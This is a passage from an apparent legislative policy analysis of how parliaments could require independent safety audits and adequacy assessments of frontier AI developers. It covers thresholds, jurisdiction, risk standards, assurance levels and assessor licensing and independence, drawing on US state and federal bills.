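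If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a rate assumed here for simple arithmetic, an ability that takes 2×10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027. A model trained with that amount would fall outside the Act, because the definition requires more than 10²⁶. If the ability were giving expert help with a biological weapon, the law would cover every developer that had it in 2026 and miss the efficient ones a year later. Anthropic accepts that the computing needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities could become appropriate. It wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

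Parliaments have reason to set thresholds that can be raised over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be well behind the best by then, and a regulator that had to supervise them all would have less time for the few that matter most.

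The argument against letting thresholds fall is that a fixed floor protects small firms. A start-up below it knows that no official can impose new duties on it without a vote in Congress. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is a good argument for fixing the money thresholds but a much weaker one for fixing the compute threshold, because the safety framework and the audits already apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion. If the Under Secretary lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵, a small firm would have to produce only the release and incident reports. A parliament could therefore let officials raise or lower the compute threshold but only raise the money thresholds.

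The lowest regulated tier in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill began at 10²⁴ operations. The bill required officials to check each year that the thresholds for high-concern systems were adequate. The blogger thezvi argued in *RTFB* that the review should also require them to remove any threshold that no longer made sense.

The European AI Office can designate a particular model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk without changing the general threshold, so other small developers are unaffected. For SB 53, California considered a slower process in which the attorney general would report a risk from smaller developers and the legislature would then have to pass a new law. The legislature dropped the idea, although Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Illinois relies on yearly reports in which an agency can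 recommend changes to the Act. For a parliament worried about delay, designation with published reasons and a right of appeal is the most useful of these methods.

### When the firm decides whether the law applies

New York City has tried an audit law that largely left companies to decide whether it covered them. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three main duties. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the software.

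For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers software only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, which depends, for example, on whether the employer gives the software's score more weight than any other factor. So even if they use identical software, one employer may need an audit and another may not. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no report and cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law does not apply, or is hiding a bad result.

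Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the less-selected group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the comparison group's. American employers commonly treat a lower ratio as a sign of discrimination. The good results may reflect fair software, but the study suggests they may also arise because employers with worse results could choose not to publish them.

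The city's regulator had little more information than the students. It kept no central collection of audits, relied on complaints, and had no legal power to investigate on its own initiative. A newsletter from the state comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reported that the regulator had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

An operation count is harder to argue about than "substantially assists", but developers still do the counting. They also decide which companies are their affiliates and which costs count as AI spending. The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of large developers, but it would include only those that had filed a disclosure statement, so a company that thought itself too small would be missing. A better clause would require anyone who trains a model above a lower threshold, say 10²⁵ operations,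 to tell the regulator and explain why the main duties do not apply. The regulator would also need power to demand the underlying records. Data-centre operators could help check those records, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on them as well as on developers.

### Binding a developer in another country

Most parliaments that might adopt such clauses have no frontier developer in their country, but they can still legislate. According to Crowell & Moring, the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in effect covers every major frontier developer in the world. However, Illinois court judgments carry weight in California, an advantage that a foreign country lacks.

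The most familiar connection is placing a product on the market. A developer that offers its model to customers in the country, as an app or as a service for other businesses, accepts the country's rules as a condition of selling there. A clause based only on this connection misses the case of a local company that buys access through a foreign subsidiary and builds the model into its own product. Also covering use in the country would close the gap, but it could bind a developer that had tried to keep local users out. The drafter can limit the clause to use that the developer knew about or could reasonably have prevented.

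Many countries will also want a representative within their borders to answer for a foreign developer. The EU's AI Act requires providers from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative there. A representative who is only a name and an address is of little use to a regulator, so the clause should require the representative to hold current copies of the safety framework and the latest assessment, and make the representative responsible for providing both to the regulator.

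A government can set conditions on what it buys without claiming authority abroad. A health ministry, for example, can refuse to buy a service unless the developer of the underlying model has passed an independent assessment, and can write that condition into a contract under domestic law. The condition has no effect on a developer that does not want government business.

An assurance duty on local businesses that use a foreign model might be simpler to impose, but it would be hard to meet without the developer's cooperation. Local Law 144 similarly bound employers, because the city had authority over them but not over software companies based elsewhere. *Null Compliance* found that neither the employers nor their auditors usually had direct access to the software company's system and training data. A British bank would have the same problem, since it cannot show an assessor anything that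 the developer won't show the bank.

Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, report the conclusions of an expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They recommend that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, while keeping the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. To provide that power, they suggest a clause extending the law to any company whose AI might do Britain "substantial and foreseeable" harm. Such a clause could reach a developer that sells nothing in Britain, but it would be a poor basis for routine audits because the developer and the regulator would first have to argue about what was foreseeable. It works better as a backstop to a market test. The question of whether Britain should also accept foreign assessors belongs with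 the rules on approving assessors.

The same paper expresses hope for a "London Effect", in which British rules change how companies behave elsewhere. This effect resembles the "Brussels effect", where companies tend to follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. CSIS, however, attributes the convergence of frontier AI rules in Europe and the United States mainly to the same companies, experts and campaign groups taking part in each debate. Britain might therefore have more influence by writing a clause that others want to copy than by relying on the size of its market. The bill the paper anticipated has not appeared. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers declined to support a ban on superintelligent AI but were exploring narrower measures on national security.

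### Where the law's reach ends

A regulator can order a foreign developer to hand over documents, but it cannot send officers to San Francisco to collect them. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so if the developer has no local assets, a penalty depends on its wanting to keep its customers in the country. The law can strengthen this incentive by requiring a current assessment as a condition of sale. A developer that withholds evidence can then no longer sell there, and the regulator does not have to collect a fine.

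The developer may decide to leave instead. A small country then loses the product and gains little safety, because the model can still be used against it. A country can also lose access for reasons outside its control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the next day the company disabled them for all customers, according to the Miami Herald. A parliament whose hospitals depend on a foreign model should give them time to switch before a ban on sales takes effect, but no clause can protect them from a US government order.

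Freely downloadable models are harder to control because nobody can withdraw every copy. Caputo and colleagues point out that harm is also harder to attribute to the original developer. They propose free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage developers of such models to take part. That may attract a developer that wants a good reputation, but it gives a reckless one no reason to apply. These models have to be assessed before publication, and the scope clause should state whether putting the files on a foreign website that local people can use counts as placing them on the market.

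A market test does not cover a model that a foreign company uses only internally. For developers under US jurisdiction, the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and large developers must send the Under Secretary a summary of those risks every three months unless they agree on another schedule. Another country could require any developer that sells products in its market to have its riskier internal models assessed as well. Anthropic's framework contains a similar requirement for published risk reports, which would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. That country's regulator would still depend on the assessor's account of models it could not inspect itself. If the developer sold nothing in the country, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's home government.

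## What must be assessed, against what standard and how often

After the scope clause, a drafter has to choose between a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer followed the rules, and an adequacy assessment, which judges whether following them would reduce the risk enough. A developer can pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy assessment on the same evidence.

### A weak framework, perfectly followed

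Suppose a developer's safety framework requires staff to send each new model 50 disguised requests for help breaking into a computer network, and allows release if the model refuses at least 45. The model refuses 48 of the 50, and the officer named in the framework signs the release. A compliance auditor reads the test log, checks the signature and passes the developer.

An adequacy assessor sees in the same log that two requests in fifty got through. If each disguised request has an independent 4% chance of success, an intruder who tries fifty has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of getting help at least once. The assessor fails the developer because of this risk and because the framework has no rules for the version without refusals that the company's engineers use.

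The compliance audit still has advantages. The developer knows in advance what it has to do, two competent auditors reading the same log should agree, and neither has to judge how much risk society should bear. But when developers write their own rules, it gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises 5,000 trial requests and sends 4,000 has a deviation to explain, even though it sent far more than a company that complied fully by promising and sending fifty. Under the FRONTIER Act text from the US House of Representatives, a developer that makes a significant change to its framework only has to publish a justification within 30 days.

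Minimum content rules can limit this problem if the auditor must check that frameworks meet them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary of Commerce will set under section 3. The bill is less clear, because section 4(a) lists its own subjects for a framework without mentioning the section 3 requirements, and the annual audit covers only compliance with the framework as published. A developer could therefore pass the audit with a framework that falls below the federal minimum. A parliament borrowing the clause should state in the Act that the framework must meet the regulations, and require the auditor to check that it does.

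### Two tiers of assessment and what each report contains

The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, under section 4(c), applies to every large developer. For very large developers, section 5 adds an "ongoing assessment" of the developer's framework, its governance, and how it monitors risks and responds to those it detects. The assessor decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Because this assessment also covers internal use, it would include the engineers' version in the example. The compliance audit would cover that version only if the framework had rules for it.

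| Subject | Compliance audit report, section 4(c) | Adequacy assessment report, section 5(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | Whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are adequate |
| Problems | Material deviations, with reasons for them | Any failure, deficiency or material weakness |
| Remedies | Recommendations for better compliance | Corrective actions needed to reach an acceptable level |
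| Management | Internal controls, including the authority of senior staff | Governance policies and practices |
| Method | Methodology and the kind of information reviewed | Scope, period covered, materials and methods |
| Limits | Not listed | Anything that prevented a thorough assessment |
| People | Personnel, conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature | A signed certificate of accuracy, competence and independence |

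The compliance report should also state its limits and the period it covers. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether the auditor examined twelve months of releases or one week. Section 4(c) requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so a developer could comply even if its reports were always late. "Substantially complied" also needs a definition. Without one, the term might cover a developer that carried out 49 of the 50 checks in its framework but omitted the only one on biological weapons. A clause could require the auditor to list every departure from the framework that affected a safeguard or a release decision, even if it involved only a small part of the framework.

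Section 5 has a gap. A very large developer must send the government a summary that includes the assessor's finding on whether the developer followed its framework, but the list of required contents for the assessor's report omits that finding. The drafter should add it to the list.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit, from 1 January 2028, of compliance with all of section 10, not just with the framework. That section lists ten subjects the framework must address, including internal use. It also requires a report on each release and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor should therefore notice that the framework in the example omits the engineers' version. The auditor would probably accept the fifty requests, because the Act requires the developer to describe its thresholds but sets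 no test of whether they are good.

The law firm Cooley lists verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures" among the features that distinguish AI audits from familiar ones. The Illinois list of report contents does not require this verification. It calls for a detailed assessment of internal controls, which could show that the right person reviewed the test results without showing that the tests were any good. The ban on false statements may extend the audit to some questions of substance, since an auditor can check whether a developer's public claim that its model cannot help an intruder is true.

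### Assessment before release

A yearly audit might reach the example model eleven months after customers started using it. The Center for AI Policy would avoid that delay by making permits depend on independent private audits. According to thezvi, the group's earlier draft, from 2024, required separate permits for computing hardware, training, possession of a model's files and deployment, and a new application for a substantial change to a model. Officials would score each application on factors such as evidence that the model was "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably behaved as intended, and the developer's plan for shutting it down.

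Such a system could stop the example model before anyone outside the company used it. But thezvi objected that a developer might spend heavily on training without knowing what score would earn a permit, and that officials could favour insiders. He wanted to turn more of the scored items into clear requirements, although he accepted that a determined company can game any purely technical rule. Someone must still decide how much safety is enough for a permit.

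Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would then be weakest when the evaluators were busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would be a sensible default for any parliament with few assessors, provided the Act also limits the number of extensions.

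### How much risk is acceptable

The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment measures a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits in a year but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the expected loss if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 2%. An assessor who puts the chance at one in a thousand calculates an expected loss of $1 billion and passes the model. Another who puts it at one in twenty calculates an expected loss of $50 billion and fails it. Since no model has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, neither assessor can base the estimate on past frequencies.

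The benefits are not much easier to measure. A developer has sales forecasts but also an incentive to make them optimistic. A safety assessor can examine a model's ability to attack a network but has no special skill in predicting how many hours the model will save accountants or whether it will help find a drug. The definition also sets no baseline for measuring benefits. If last year's model already does nearly everything the new one does, the new one's total benefits could be enormous even though its additional benefits are small.

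The comparison also counts all anticipated benefits but only catastrophic harms. It would include the fees that honest customers saved but leave out losses from many separate frauds. The test also allows a more useful product to be more dangerous. If benefits in the example rose to $100 billion, the permitted yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would rise to 10%, and many of the people exposed to it might never use the model.

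A fixed ceiling on risk would remove benefits from the calculation. An Act could, for instance, forbid any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Parliament would then have openly decided how much risk was acceptable. Even this figure may be less strict than it looks, because 200 models at the ceiling would together carry a yearly risk of about 2%, if their risks were independent.

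The greater difficulty is proving that models meet the ceiling. Even if no catastrophe occurred, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of combined model use to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000 per year of use. Two hundred models in constant use would take 150 years to accumulate that much. An assessor could only infer compliance from tests and assumptions about how people might misuse a model, and a precise legal limit might make those assumptions look firmer than they are. A ceiling is still useful as a policy target for whoever writes the detailed requirements.

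A standard of reasonable care needs no numerical threshold. New York's RAISE bill, as introduced in March 2025, would have required developers to prevent "unreasonable risks of critical harm", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York*. Lawyers in common-law countries know this kind of test from negligence cases, where a court considers what a careful person would have done. An assessor could find the fifty requests unreasonable by comparing them with the thousands that a more careful developer sends, but could not make that comparison if every developer sent fifty. Courts also usually apply the test after an injury, when the facts are known, whereas an assessor has to apply it before anyone knows what will go wrong.

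Minimum standards set by government would give the assessor something more definite. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a regulator set standards for five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research and development;
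- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each of these risks, a developer's framework would have to explain how the company tests for it and why its methods are sufficient. The framework would also state which test results require a response and when the company notifies the authorities. An adequacy assessment under this plan determines whether the framework meets the standards in force. If the regulator had required several thousand trial requests and tests of internal versions, the framework in the example would fail without any debate about the model's value to the economy.

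This approach moves the hardest judgement from the assessor to the regulator, who can make it in public and for all developers at once. ARI would go further and reserve the adequacy assessment itself for government, while accredited private assessors could eventually help check compliance. Its standards could draw on what developers already do well, but industry practice would not limit them. To keep the minimum from becoming all anyone checks, the blueprint would also require examiners to report an imminent risk of severe harm even if neither the standards nor the developer's framework covered it.

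The blueprint's weaker feature is a rule that standards may never fall below a level already set. The regulator could relax a technical requirement only if the public kept the same margin of safety, which nobody can yet measure well. An official who cannot loosen a standard that proves too strict may set the first one too low. A parliament could permit a reduction if the regulator published evidence that the old requirement did no good.

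Government minimum standards are the most practical of these tests for a new statute. They also fit the Commons committee's view that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. The government can weigh benefits against risks when it chooses the standards, but a private assessor should not have to do this for the whole country twice a year.

### How much confidence an assessment gives

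A standard determines what a developer has to achieve. The reader of a report also needs to know how thoroughly the assessor checked. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe this second matter, and the claim that only ten engineers use the version without refusals shows how they differ:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The assessor could test the released model thoroughly but would largely have to accept the claim about the ten engineers.
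- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at risks across the company. The assessor might read the access records and interview some of the engineers.
- AAL-3 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked and cover more of the company's systems and processes. The assessor might look for ways to use the model that leave no access record.
- AAL-4 would let the assessor rule out significant deception, such as a second copy of the model that the company had kept off its records.

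The paper recommends AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The other two levels are not yet feasible. A higher level means stronger evidence for the assessment's findings, not a safer developer. An AAL-2 assessment could find good evidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

If a statute named a level, developers would know how much scrutiny to expect, and a quick test of the public model could not pass as a full audit. But the statute would then depend on a scale that comes from a single paper, published in January 2026, and may be revised. Adopting the scale as it stood on a given date could leave the law outdated, while adopting it as revised from time to time would let private researchers change developers' legal duties without a vote.

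Parliament can get most of the benefit by writing AAL-2's useful features into the Act in ordinary words: access to non-public records, interviews with staff, and independent checks of the developer's important claims. The regulator can then refer to a named level in guidance. Assessors should also identify in every report which findings rest only on the developer's word, a duty that would remain useful under any scale.

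### Legislating before the tests are ready

Khan's most serious objection to an assurance law is that assessors may have few methods to use. She finds no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Methods for cyber and biological capabilities are also unsettled, and there are no common audit standards yet. An obligation to monitor something cannot bind anyone if nobody can define what must be monitored. In her view, the duties listed in the blueprint are really steps in a sequence, and the early steps are missing.

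The wording of the American texts supports her. The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but those standards do not cover how to find out whether a model hides its abilities during a test. The FRONTIER Act replaces "standards" with "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which is more accurate but gives auditors little more guidance.

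The objection is much stronger against adequacy assessments than against compliance audits. Even without agreement on the best test, an auditor can establish today whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether someone suppressed a result, and whether the named officer approved the release. These findings also supply evidence about which tests work. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave society exposed. California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, although the report adds that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

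Staged commencement gives assessors time to prepare. The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit duty a year later, according to Latham & Watkins. But delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. Khan notes that American officials still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report such incidents. A parliament should therefore pair the delay with a funded programme and a date for publishing the first test methods.

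Leaving assessment methods to later regulations avoids fixing them in the Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments, and applicants to become assessors must explain which methods they will use and how they will keep them current. An assessor can lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The drawback of this flexibility is that whoever writes the tests largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that regulators need technical help from developers, but would have the public body publish the methods, get them independently validated and keep the final say over their content.

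Assessors also need to be able to admit uncertainty. Section 5 requires the assessment report to describe any limits on the assessor's ability to judge the framework, including limits on access or information. This would stop a developer from presenting a limited assessment as an unqualified one. The bill does not specify what happens when the assessor cannot tell whether mitigation is adequate. If the only possible findings were "adequate" and "inadequate", assessors who depended on developers for work would have an incentive to choose "adequate".

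A clause should provide a third finding, "insufficient evidence", and attach legal consequences to it, so that the least understood risks are not treated the most leniently. For a model that people already use, the finding could require more tests by a fixed date. For an unreleased model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, it could postpone release for a limited period while the developer supplied better evidence.

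### When to assess again

How often an assessor should examine something depends on how quickly it can change. A yearly audit is reasonable for a company's chain of command but too infrequent for a filter that an engineer can switch off in a minute. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews for matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after major events such as releases and serious incidents. They recommend automated monitoring for features that can change daily, including the settings of a model in use.

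The FRONTIER Act's six-month maximum could leave a new model without outside assessment for months after its release. If an assessor reported on 1 March and the developer released a much more capable model on 2 March, the next regular report might not be due until 1 September. The developer would have to publish its own risk assessment with the model, but section 5 would not require the outside assessor to examine the model first. Cooley describes a stricter rule in Vietnam, where high-risk AI systems must undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes.

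Two provisions of the FRONTIER Act allow assessments between regular reports. Section 5(h) lets the Under Secretary order an assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the developer has made corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk, including after a serious incident or a substantial modification to a model. Section 5(i) requires the assessor to send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that the developer's response to an earlier report has become inaccurate or misleading.

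Both provisions apply only to very large developers and depend on someone noticing the change. ARI would let incident reports and whistleblower disclosures prompt an examination, which is particularly useful for problems inside a company that customers could not see. The 2024 draft from the Center for AI Policy had an even earlier trigger. As thezvi describes it, developers of medium-concern systems would test them monthly during training, and stop and report if a system scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks. A fixed score is a clear rule, but officials would have to replace a benchmark once ordinary, harmless models could pass it.

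The definition of "substantial modification" needs fixing before another country adopts it. In the US House of Representatives text, it means a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is circular, so it doesn't tell a developer which changes it must assess. The emphasis on deployment could also exclude further training that makes an internal model more dangerous. The Under Secretary would have to supply criteria by regulation, but the Act itself should mention changes in capability, safeguards and use, as the Commons committee proposed.

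Developers update models constantly, so even a good general definition will produce disputes. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each audit finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when an important condition no longer holds. A parliament could turn that into a short clause:

> An assessment report must state the conditions on which each finding depends. When any of those conditions no longer holds, the finding ceases to have effect and the developer must notify [name of regulator] within [four] working days.

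For the model in the example, the conditions might be that the refusals stay switched on, only ten named engineers can use the version without them, and further training adds no more than 5% to the computing used so far. A new colour scheme for the app would not affect the finding. Giving an eleventh engineer access would end it immediately, which may be too strict. The assessor would therefore have to choose conditions that matter and allow for ordinary changes in staff.

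## Who may assess: approval, independence, payment and liability

A law that requires an assessment must also settle who may carry it out. American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed letting the developer choose, registering assessors, licensing them, or having a public body do the assessment.

### Four ways to approve an assessor

Illinois lets developers choose their own auditors. Its Act requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies but names no authority to approve them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A developer can therefore hire an auditor without waiting for approval. But no official considers the auditor's competence until a report exists, and a firm that has never tested a model can write a report that looks much like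 a good one.

From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without joining a public register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state will publish details that auditors supply and take reports of misconduct from the public. It can also investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. The digest describes no test of competence, so being registered will not mean that the state has found an auditor competent. Anthropic's draft federal bill also relies on a register.

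Licensing adds an official judgement of the assessor's methods, staff and independence. California's SB 813, enacted on the same day as AB 1405, uses the milder word "designation". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must "consider" whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. A drafter who wants to exclude applicants that fail these tests should write "must be satisfied that" instead. Developers do not have to hire a designated IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

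Ohio's HB 628 would also create a voluntary licence, issued by the state's attorney general. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the bill, an IVO could choose which risks it assesses. An organisation licensed for its work on biased hiring software might then advertise itself to a frontier developer as a licensed IVO, which would be true but misleading. Licences should name the categories of risk they cover.

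Under ARI's blueprint, government teams would conduct every examination at first. One team would test models, and another would examine each company's practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest American banks. Representative Josh Gottheimer has also proposed mandatory government review. A public examiner doesn't rely on developers for repeat business, but it needs funding from the legislature and has to compete for staff with developers that can pay more.

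| Design | Example | Official check before work starts | Who picks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | Illinois Act | None | Developer |
| Public register | California AB 1405 | Registration, with no competence test in the digest | Developer |
| Licence or designation | FRONTIER Act, Ohio HB 628, California SB 813 | Review of methods, expertise and independence | Developer |
| Public examiner | First phase of ARI's blueprint | Government recruits its own examiners | Government |

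A parliament can combine these approaches. The FRONTIER Act requires a licence for the adequacy assessment, which calls for much more judgement, but not for the yearly compliance audit. This division is sensible, but a register of compliance auditors would improve it at little cost. A regulator could then notice if the same auditor had passed five developers whose frameworks all had the same gap.

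### The FRONTIER Act's licence, step by step

An applicant for a licence first sends a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce. Under section 3(c) of the US House of Representatives text, the plan must cover the applicant's tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them. It must also name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the work. The Under Secretary can set up panels of experts on particular risks to advise on whether to grant the licence.

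The Under Secretary must then find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. No assessor can ensure that, because the developer decides whether to fix the problems an assessor finds. Read strictly, the test would disqualify every honest applicant. A cautious official might then license nobody, and the duty to obtain an adequacy assessment would never begin. A parliament borrowing the clause should instead require that the plan be likely to detect inadequate mitigation, which an assessor can control.

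Licensing just one IVO could put developers in breach through no fault of their own, because their one-year deadline starts once a licensed IVO has capacity for "an engagement". If the only licensed IVO has room for one client and five developers need an assessment, four of them will be in breach a year later, each facing a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The clause should instead count how many clients licensed IVOs can take, or start the duty for each developer when an IVO is available to it.

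A licensed IVO can subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. It remains responsible for the whole report, and the subcontractor must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A small team of biological weapons experts can therefore contribute without building the capacity to examine an entire company.

The regulations must list findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence, including these:

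- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence;
- models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has broken its duties under section 5.

An IVO can answer the finding about failed models by showing that it identified the weakness, that it recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure came from the developer's inaction rather than its own work. This defence protects an assessor that gave a clear warning, but it also gives every assessor a reason to list dozens of possible weaknesses in case one later causes trouble. A developer may then miss the one that matters. Requiring assessors to rank weaknesses by severity and explain the ranking would make padding the list less useful.

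Mandatory revocation is also too blunt for a small market. If three IVOs serve six developers and one loses its licence, two developers may have no assessor. SB 813 requires California's agency to develop procedures for suspension as well as termination. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and match the response to the seriousness of the failing. An assessor with a minor problem would get a deadline to correct it, one with an unsupported conclusion would redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failings would receive no new work while the authority reviewed its status.

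### Who chooses the assessor and who pays

Developers profit from frontier models, so there is a good case for making them pay for assessment, but letting them choose the assessor is much harder to justify. Kalkar and colleagues compare that arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk of the underlying mortgages.

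Banning result-dependent fees removes only part of an assessor's financial dependence on the developer. Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to make its compliance auditor's payment conditional on the findings, and under SB 813, California's agency is to look for the same rule in designated IVOs. Suppose an assessor earns $6 million of its $10 million annual revenue from one developer. Even if its contract guarantees the full fee for a damning report, the developer can still decline to hire it again next year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to be vulnerable to such dependence.

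Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit. It bans fees that depend on the result and bars an auditor from serving the same company for more than ten years in a row. The platforms chose their own auditors for the first round, mainly large accounting firms. Several of the reports published in late 2024 nevertheless found breaches, so a paying client does not always get a clean report. The published findings do not show what the auditors missed. They are also better evidence for compliance audits than for adequacy assessments, because an auditor can more easily check whether a platform gives users a complaints form than whether it has done enough about risks to elections.

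Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, and that an administrator independent of both developers and assessors select the IVO. Candidates would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation, and the administrator would compare prices only among those that met the technical and security requirements. A developer could object to an assessor's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. The IVO would be paid as it reached milestones, such as completing the data collection and delivering the final report, and would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

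Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from guaranteed funded work. The proposal would still give assessors less reason to write mild reports in the hope of winning the next contract. Its main practical difficulty is that the fund would have very few contributors. If five developers paid equal shares and one left the market, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, while the remaining developers' models would need as much work as before. The paper therefore recommends advance payment and a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents.

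ARI also wants a regulator to collect and distribute fees, but would leave developers some choice. In the second phase of its plan, the government and one accredited IVO chosen by the developer would each examine the developer in every risk category. In the third phase, the developer would still choose one IVO, but the government would assign another. A marked difference between the two examinations would prompt a review. This would give the regulator a useful check on the IVO the developer chose, but it would be expensive. With six developers and ARI's five risk categories, the third phase would require sixty IVO examinations in each cycle, in addition to the share the government would always do itself.

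Common-law drafters have a simpler model in British financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent review of a firm by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator could use the same power without creating a fund. This is probably the better choice for a country where only two or three developers need assessment. The Act should give the regulator the power to appoint the reviewer, at least for adequacy assessments.

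### Shares, job offers and other ties

Section 4(c) bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent ban for IVOs and leaves their conflict rules to regulations. IVOs have more power over developers than compliance auditors do, but the Act itself does less to protect their independence, and a new administration could remove protections that exist only in regulations. A parliament should put the basic bans for both in primary legislation and leave the details, such as how to treat shares held through a pension fund, to regulations.

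A ban on interests between organisations also doesn't cover the individuals who carry out evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude from an evaluation anyone who directly owns shares in the company, or whose immediate family does. They would also stop IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Otherwise an assessor might find a weakness, earn a large fee for fixing it, and then have to judge its own repair.

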